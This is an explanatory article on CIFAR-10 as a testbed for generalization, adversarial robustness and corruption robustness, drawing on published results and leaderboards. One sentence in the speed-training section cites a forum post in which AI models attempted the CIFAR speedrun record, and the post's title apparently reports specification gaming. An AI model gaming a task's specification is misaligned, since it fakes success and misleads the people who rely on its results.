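# CIFAR-10 as a testbed for robustness and generalization research

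## What CIFAR-10 is and why researchers test on it

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 pictures in each. Every picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, so a classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created the dataset at the University of Toronto. It is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project (Krizhevsky, 2009, *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*).

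Researchers train a classifier on the 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-10's training set, then test it on the 10,000 images in the test set, which should play no part in training. The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

### Where the pictures came from

CIFAR-10's images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built by groups at MIT and New York University. They searched for every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English, on search engines such as Google, Flickr and Altavista. For each noun they kept up to about 3,000 images and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The search term served as a label, though a very unreliable one.

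To get reliable labels, Krizhevsky's group paid students by the hour. Each student received one class and looked through the pictures filed under its name and under narrower WordNet terms, such as cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate for "ship". The student only had to remove any that didn't belong. A picture could stay if it was photo-realistic, showed a single prominent object of the class, and would likely prompt the class name as an answer to the question "What is in this picture?" Unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects were acceptable. The group also told students in the instruction sheet that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out, which probably biased the dataset towards clear cases.

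Krizhevsky and colleagues then checked every label themselves. To remove duplicates, they measured the distance between pictures (the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values) and rejected pairs that were too close. Finally, they randomly assigned 5,000 pictures of each class to the training set and the remaining 1,000 to the test set.

This procedure produced an unusual sample of the ten classes. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) traced the pictures back to their original search terms to build a new test set with the same mixture. The most common term in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber", at 0.92% of the whole dataset, or about 9% of the airplanes. "Stealth_fighter" is third, and the two terms together supply roughly one airplane in six, while the term "airplane" supplies fewer than one in a hundred.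 Among the birds, "cassowary" is slightly more common than "bird".

In 2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10's pictures came from, took it offline and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had reported that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs and that some of its pictures were offensive. CIFAR-10 did not inherit those labels, since it has only its own ten class names, and people had looked at every picture before including it. Krizhevsky still offers the download on his page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, which does not mention the withdrawal. The withdrawal still affects anyone who wants new pictures that match CIFAR-10, because the natural source is the collection the originals came from. Recht and colleagues could still draw on it in 2018, but doing so today would go against its creators'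 request.

### Training, testing and generalization

Generalization is a classifier's ability to label pictures that it did not learn from. Recht and colleagues define a classifier f's error formally as the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new picture x with correct label y, drawn from a distribution D. This probability can't be computed without a precise description of D, which nobody has, so researchers estimate it from the error rate on the test set. The test set's 10,000 pictures make the estimate fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 percentage points for a classifier with 90% accuracy and about ±0.3 points for one with 97%.

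The estimate rests on two conditions. First, the classifier must not depend on the test set, which becomes less true whenever researchers choose between models by their test results. Second, the test pictures must come from the same distribution as the pictures the classifier will later be used on. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. CIFAR-10's test set involves essentially no shift, because a random draw separated it from the training set, and stealth bombers, for example, should be about equally common in both. A high score is therefore good evidence of how well a model will classify further pictures from the same source, but much weaker evidence of how well it will classify airplanes in general.

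Researchers hold out a test set because even 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training pictures may not show that a classifier has learned anything it can apply to new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained each of several standard neural networks twice on CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with every training label replaced by one picked at random from the ten. In the second run, a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck" and the next frog "horse". The pictures, network and training settings stayed the same. The results below are for training without weight decay or random cropping, two common techniques for improving test accuracy.

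| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | true | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | true | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

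A network can't learn anything from random labels that applies to new pictures, so test accuracy falls to 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still fit the training set almost perfectly, which they can only have done by memorizing it. The training accuracies of the two Inception runs are therefore not enough to tell which run produced a useful classifier.

The result also challenged a standard way to guarantee generalization, which is to show that a family of models is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. Rademacher complexity, a common measure of this, is the average degree to which the best model in the family can match labels assigned by coin flips, with 1 as a perfect match. The lower it is, the smaller the possible gap between training and test error. Networks that fit random labels perfectly have a complexity close to 1, so the guarantee no longer usefully limits that gap. Zhang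 and colleagues also could not attribute the difference to techniques that discourage memorization. Adding weight decay and random cropping raised the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalized quite well without them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes from the same experiment that a proof that a training method converges may provide no information about generalization, since the method works on random labels too.

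This doesn't mean that a network trained on true labels only memorizes. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training picture, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks learned whatever regularity remained and memorized the rest.

### Faults in the test set

A model's capacity to memorize matters for CIFAR-10 because some test images have near-duplicates in the training set. The original duplicate check compared pixel values, so it could miss shifted, stretched or recoloured copies, which can differ from the original in nearly every pixel.

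Recht and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training set for about 800 test pictures, 8% of the total. They compared each test picture with its ten nearest training pictures under two measures of similarity, and counted a pair as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found far fewer. They counted 286 test pictures with a duplicate in the training set and another 39 with a duplicate inside the test set, together 3.25%. They considered only the nearest training picture, as measured by a neural network's internal features, and one annotator checked the pairs from most to least similar until 20 in a row were plainly different. The two counts probably differ because of these choices, as there is no sharp line between a near copy and a merely similar picture.

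Either way, the duplicates raise scores only slightly and by about the same amount for every model, so comparisons between models still hold. A classifier with 93% clean accuracy that gets all 800 of the suspect pictures right still labels 8,500 of the other 9,200 correctly, or 92.4%. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates they had found with new pictures and retested six network designs. Error rose by 0.41 percentage points on average, and the only change in the ranking was that two designs whose original scores differed by 0.01 points swapped places.

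Some test labels are also wrong or doubtful. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) flagged 275 test pictures whose labels conflicted with the predictions of a network that had not been trained on those pictures. Five paid workers then reviewed each one. For 54 pictures, 0.54% of the test set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. Many of these labels are not clearly wrong, since a majority agreed on the network's alternative in only 18 cases and the workers reached no majority for anything in 32. There may also be more errors, because nobody checked the pictures that the network had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the known errors left the ranking of models unchanged.

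### Why researchers kept using it

CIFAR-10 is small and quick to train on. The whole dataset is a 163-megabyte download, and Barz and Denzler attribute its popularity to its tiny pictures and manageable size, which make training fast. A standard training run for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, takes about five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), according to *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024). Jordan's own recipe reached 94% clean accuracy in 3.29 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. In October 2026, *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* reported 3.68 seconds per run for a version of that recipe on an RTX 4090, a gaming card. People now also use the speed record as a task for AI systems. In one test, described in the LessWrong forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, AI models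 tried to beat the best time so far, 1.98 seconds on an A100.

Training this fast makes it practical to study questions that require many runs. Accuracy varies by chance between runs of the same recipe, typically with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Jordan calculates that confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs, or 11 hours of computing with the standard ResNet-18 and a little over 7 minutes with the fast recipe. Robustness research especially needs fast runs, because training a classifier on attacked pictures requires attacking each picture repeatedly during training.

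Researchers also choose CIFAR-10 because so many others have used it. It was the second most common dataset in 2017 papers at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Recht and colleagues could take code for their deep networks from public repositories. Researchers can therefore compare a new method with many older ones on the same images, even across many years. In 2011 the best published accuracy was 80.5%, from a method that used 26 times as much computation as Jordan's recipe for 94%, so the whole improvement must come from better methods.

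CIFAR-10 has little room left, however, to measure improvements in ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best clean accuracy at 99.50%, and that figure has barely moved since about 2020. One person who tried the task in 2011 scored about 94%. An accuracy of 99.50% leaves 50 mistakes in 10,000 pictures, and Northcutt and colleagues' workers would not confirm about that many test labels. Further gains may therefore reflect the labels more than the classifier.

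High accuracy on unaltered pictures is an advantage for harder tests. If a classifier labels nearly every original correctly, a mistake on an altered copy is almost certainly due to the alteration rather than to the difficulty of the original. There is also plenty of room for improvement on these tests. Bunzel compared 98 classifiers built to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to cause an error. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The most robust classifier labelled 93.6% of the test pictures correctly before the attack and 75.28% after it.

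## Tests against deliberate attack

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within a stated limit. The usual limit on CIFAR-10, also used in Bunzel's comparison, is a change of at most 8 to each colour value on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers write this as an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, because the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value. They usually also assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights.

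### The standard attack and the standard defence

Both come from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the task of training a robust classifier as a single formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, chosen from the set S of permitted changes. On CIFAR-10, S contains every change that moves no colour value by more than 8. The attacker looks for the permitted change with the highest loss ("max"), and the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible ("min") on average over all pictures (E).

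Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each of the 3,072 colour values, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge.

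Suppose a colour value starts at 100 and may change by at most 8, the step size is 2, and raising the value raises the loss. The value climbs to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

Adversarial training runs PGD on the training pictures and adjusts the weights to label the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2, from a random starting point within the limit. The method would fail if PGD often stopped at a weak attack when a much stronger one existed nearby. To check, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many places but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

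The same wide network was trained in three ways. The one-step attack in the table is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step in the direction of the gradient's sign.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Under one-step attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

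The middle row shows why testing a defence only against the attack it trained on can mislead. That network was more accurate on pictures altered by its training attack than on clean ones, yet PGD defeated it completely. Mądry and colleagues described their model's 45.8% accuracy under attack as "still far from satisfactory". They published the model and challenged others to break it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists its accuracy as 87.14% on clean pictures and 44.04% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks from 2020. The original estimate was therefore less than two percentage points too high.

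### Defences that only looked robust

Few defences from those years held up as well. An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. PGD needs a useful gradient. If a defence rounds the colour values to a few levels, for example, tiny changes to the input usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. Randomness inside the classifier also hinders PGD by making the gradient noisy. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts how Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference by getting around hidden gradients.

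Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack to catch such cases without any tuning by the user. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximizes cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The second searches the same way but uses a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The loss divides this gap by another gap between scores, so a defence cannot weaken the attack just by multiplying all its scores by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where they are missing. According to Talluri, when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defences, they found lower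 robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It admits only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and do not solve an optimization problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test is reliable for other defences, so each needs an attack designed for it. A defence may therefore be missing from the leaderboard because it is ineligible rather than because it is weak.

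Even within the rules, some published defences gave almost no protection. On RobustBench's list of April 2026, the 2020 defence ClusTR has a clean accuracy of 91.03% but a robust accuracy of 0.00%, no higher than that of an undefended network. Another defence, published at the major conference ICLR in 2020, has a robust accuracy of 0.26%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a defence's robustness, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest score under any attack, including adaptive attacks designed for one particular defence. Three entries, each of which adds a component to an existing robust network, show why this column is needed.

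| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features, and the neural ODE block processes those features with a differential equation. In all three cases the component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but a better attack brought the score below that of the original network. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust classifier is the AutoAttack score for MeanSparse, so 73.10% is the better estimate. RobustBench therefore ranks the unmodified network first.

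### What raised robust accuracy

Most progress since 2017 has come from more training data and larger networks. The scores below are the lowest known for each RobustBench entry.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra pictures without human labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
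| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leaderboard can also be used to estimate roughly how much extra data and network size each contributed to the 2020 network's score. The same network scored 57.14% without extra data, so the data added almost nine points. A smaller network from the same paper scored 62.76% with extra data, so the larger size added about three.

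Synthetic pictures come from generative models that have learned to produce images resembling those in CIFAR-10. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another, on different mixtures of real and generated pictures. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% when trained only on CIFAR-10's own training set, 73.77% with nine generated pictures for every real one, and 73.56% with no real pictures.

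Their largest model, trained for much longer, had 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. That is above the 73.71% of the leaderboard's top entry, although the model is not on the April 2026 list. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reported a higher figure after replacing the final layer of the 73.71% network. In Wang's own test, which used a quarter of the test images, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer hides gradients, so Wang designed an attack to get around this. But the layer is an added component like the three above, and someone else still needs to confirm the gain with their own adaptive attack.

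### How far more data and computing can go

The 73.71% network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether the remaining errors were only a matter of scale. To find out, they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used:

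L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures match real ones, so the formula can be used to estimate the result for perfect synthetic data. It accurately predicted the loss for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit.

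It also found that, with good data, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous leader was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation as that 267-million-weight leader, beat it by about one point. The 73.71% network used more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

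At larger scales, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 high-end chips. These figures are rough because they extend the formula to as much as a billion times the computation of the group's best network. They also assume current methods, so a better training method or network design could change them considerably.

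Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked pictures no longer showed the object in their label, which would put a ceiling on accuracy. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. Assuming the three people would have got the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels comes from this estimate.

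The claim is somewhat too strong. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Only 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, failed this rule. Some of the human errors also had nothing to do with the attack. The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked pictures, 25% lower than on the originals, so they must have misjudged a good number of the originals too. Such errors would account for three or four of the roughly ten points.

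The invalid pictures are still a problem for the benchmark. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for instance because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human average rises to 96.46%. The exact ceiling remains uncertain because only three people took part, all from the research team, but 100% is probably not the right target at this limit.

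### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones do. Bunzel found that the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12.01 points below the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.50%. Robustness accounts for only part of this gap, since many of the 98 use older or smaller networks that would not reach 99.50% under ordinary training. Bunzel also compared 96 of the models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 points. The 41 models with an exact match lost almost the same amount, 7.92 points on average. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues also lost 7.9 points, dropping from 95.2% to 87.3%.

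The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk as robustness has improved. The ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.85 percentage points, and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues trails it by less than four. Robust training also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

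### Has the field fitted itself to one test?

Most of these numbers come from one set of attacks at one limit, and that practice continues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 8/255 by default and calls AutoAttack the most reliable benchmark. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Researchers may therefore have learned to build classifiers that do well on this test without being more broadly robust.

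In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argued that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically large. They attacked an ordinary network and trained a simple detector to recognize attacked pictures by their frequency patterns, the mix of coarse and fine variation in each image. AutoAttack fooled the network on every picture, but one version of the detector caught all of them. The same detector missed 53% of pictures from DeepFool and 43% from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that fools the network. AutoAttack's pictures also became easier to detect at higher resolutions, so Lorenz and colleagues doubt that results on CIFAR-10 carry over to larger images.

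Their experiment shows that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about whether AutoAttack measures robustness well. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in 2017 with attacks that were. The network also had no defence, so a much smaller change would probably have fooled it. The invalid pictures in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues are better evidence that 8/255 is too large, because Croce and colleagues justify the standard limits on the grounds that the correct label should stay the same.

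Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested the dependence on one limit and one norm more directly. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that causes an error, which gives a model's robust accuracy at every limit at once. They tested 20 models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They measured changes with four norms: ℓ∞, ℓ2 (the square root of the summed squared changes), ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ0 (the number of values changed).

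At the standard ℓ∞ limits, AutoAttack's results on 13 models differed from those of the new attacks by an average of only 0.2 points, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The choice of norm mattered far more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ fell to the bottom half under each of the other three norms. Its accuracy was 66.7% at the usual ℓ∞ limit but only 7.8% under ℓ1 attacks with a total change of 12, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96, so the ℓ1 attacks lowered accuracy more with a much smaller total change, concentrated on fewer values. Rankings under ℓ2 also depended on the limit, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as it varied.

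The criticism is therefore mostly right about the norm but mostly wrong about the attacks. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the extra attacks on RobustBench usually lower the AutoAttack score by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The 2020 network's score, for example, fell from 65.88% to 65.87%. The large corrections affect defences with unusual components, and the leaderboard's maintainers invite adaptive attacks to find them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small changes of this kind is necessary but not sufficient.

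RobustBench also has separate rankings for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and for ImageNet. Some advances carry over between datasets. Wu and colleagues' method beat the leaders they compared it with on CIFAR-10 under both norms, and on CIFAR-100 by 44.07% to 42.67%. The best type of network has varied more between datasets. When they wrote, transformers already led on ImageNet, while convolutional WideResNets still held the top places on both CIFAR datasets.

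## Tests against noise, blur and weather

Camera shake, frost on the lens and file compression also degrade images. Researchers call such changes common corruptions. Nobody designs them to fool a particular classifier, so researchers usually measure average accuracy rather than accuracy under the worst change an attacker can find. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test.

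### The benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that imitate 15 types of damage in four families.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Gaussian noise, for example, can appear in low light, and an elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Each type has five severities, making 75 corrupted versions of every test picture. Where possible, the effect varies between pictures, so the fog in one differs from the fog in another.

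The paper is mainly about ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller dataset released with it for "even quicker experimentation", according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. It contains 750,000 images, made up of 75 corrupted versions of each of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set, with the original labels.

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier performs on types of corruption it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. Researchers may train on other distortions. Four more corruptions, one per family, are available for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

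### Two ways to score it

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a classifier with a baseline model. The corruption error for one type of corruption c is

CE(c) = [E₁(c) + E₂(c) + … + E₅(c)] / [B₁(c) + B₂(c) + … + B₅(c)]

Here Eₛ(c) is the classifier's error rate at severity s, and Bₛ(c) is that of the baseline, an early deep network called AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, given as a percentage. Dividing by the baseline's error rates adjusts for difficulty, since fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

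For CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually skip the division and report the plain average error or accuracy over all types and severities. The plain average and the divided score can give different results, as in this invented example with only two corruptions.

| Classifier | Error in fog | Error under noise | Plain average | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 50% | 35% | 100% |
| A | 40% | 10% | 25% | 110% |
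| B | 10% | 40% | 25% | 65% |

Classifiers A and B have the same plain average, although A does badly in fog and B under noise. B has the better mCE because the baseline makes few mistakes in fog, so A's extra mistakes there count for more. Neither score shows where a classifier fails, so someone who needs one for foggy conditions would have to look at the results for each condition.

### AugMix

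Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced a training method that later work still uses as a standard comparison. It alters each training picture in four steps:

1. Choose one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating or shifting the picture, and apply them in sequence.
2. Repeat this from the same original until there are three altered pictures.
3. Average the three, pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
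4. Blend the result with the original in a random proportion.

A long sequence of operations can make a picture unrecognizable, and the blending prevents this while keeping plenty of variety. To follow the benchmark's rule, Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the 15 corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

AugMix makes two such mixtures of every picture and trains the network with the loss

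L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

The network's predicted class probabilities are p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the mixtures. L is the ordinary loss for the original, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three predictions disagree. With M as their average, it equals

JS = ⅓ ( KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M] )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS is zero when all three predictions are identical. If the network labels the original "frog" but a mixture "cat", JS is large, and training pushes the predictions together.

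Averaged over four network designs, error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5% with AugMix. The best of the four, a ResNeXt, went from 27.5% to 10.9%. Most of the gain seems to come from the mixed pictures rather than the consistency term. In Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted pictures was 74.6% with standard training, 86.6% with the mixed pictures alone and 88.6% with both parts of AugMix.

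RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for CIFAR-10-C. As of August 2025, two entries shared first place with 92.78% accuracy: an ensemble of heavily pruned networks from 2021, and NoisyMix from 2022, which combines AugMix with added noise. The best AugMix entry had 89.09%, and a network with standard training had 73.46%.

The leaderboard had no entries from after 2022, and a newer method has passed its top score. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54% on corrupted pictures and 97.01% on unaltered ones. They added generated pictures to the training set and repainted some pictures in the styles of artworks, so that the network would rely more on shape than on texture. NoisyMix reached 92.8% when they trained it for the same length of time. The lead is small, and part of it may be luck, since they reported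 the best of three runs. Generated pictures greatly improved robustness against attack, but on their own they raised accuracy on corrupted pictures only from 71.55% to 72.76%.

### What noise training and adversarial training do

Adding random noise to training pictures is a more direct way to prepare a network for noise. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared this method with adversarial training and with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations. They removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the benchmark contains them. Their 15 corruptions included speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost.

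| Accuracy on | Standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

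Adversarial training gave higher average accuracy than standard training but a worse mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's error on each corruption by the standard network's error and averages the ratios. On brightness changes, for example, the adversarially trained network had an error of 13.0% and the standard network 5.1%, a ratio of about 255%. A few ratios this large on easy corruptions outweighed the gains on hard ones.

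Yin and colleagues explained the pattern in terms of frequency, where low frequencies are coarse variation in an image and high frequencies are fine variation. They subtracted each original image from its corrupted copy and found that fog and contrast mostly affect low frequencies, while noise has much more of its energy in high frequencies. When they added noise at one frequency at a time, the standard network was vulnerable at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks far more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. Both methods apparently train a network to ignore fine detail and depend on coarse patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

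Frequency doesn't fully explain how robust a network is to a corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the size of the changes made to the training images. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with different ℓ∞ limits on these changes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7% at a limit of 1/255 but 73.8% at the usual 8/255, slightly below standard training. The larger limit reduces clean accuracy more, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. Even the smallest ℓ2 limit they tried worsened results on fog and contrast.

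Larger networks built to resist attacks of size 8/255 can still gain accuracy on corrupted images. All the networks on the RobustBench corruption list built to resist such attacks score above the list's standard network. The large 2020 network trained with extra data, for example, scores 81.84%.

The benefit also seems to depend on the dataset. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, again especially on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that such comparisons used existing models without adjusting the limit. But even with a well-chosen ℓ∞ limit, their own accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose only from 47.5% to 47.7%.

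Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noise of one strength did best on noise of about that strength and worse on weaker or stronger noise. Leaving half the training images clean raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%.

### Do methods fit the 15 corruptions?

A method can prepare a network for the test without using any of the listed corruptions. AugMix excludes blur, for example, but it can average a picture with shifted copies of itself, and the result looks much like motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tests how much such resemblances matter.

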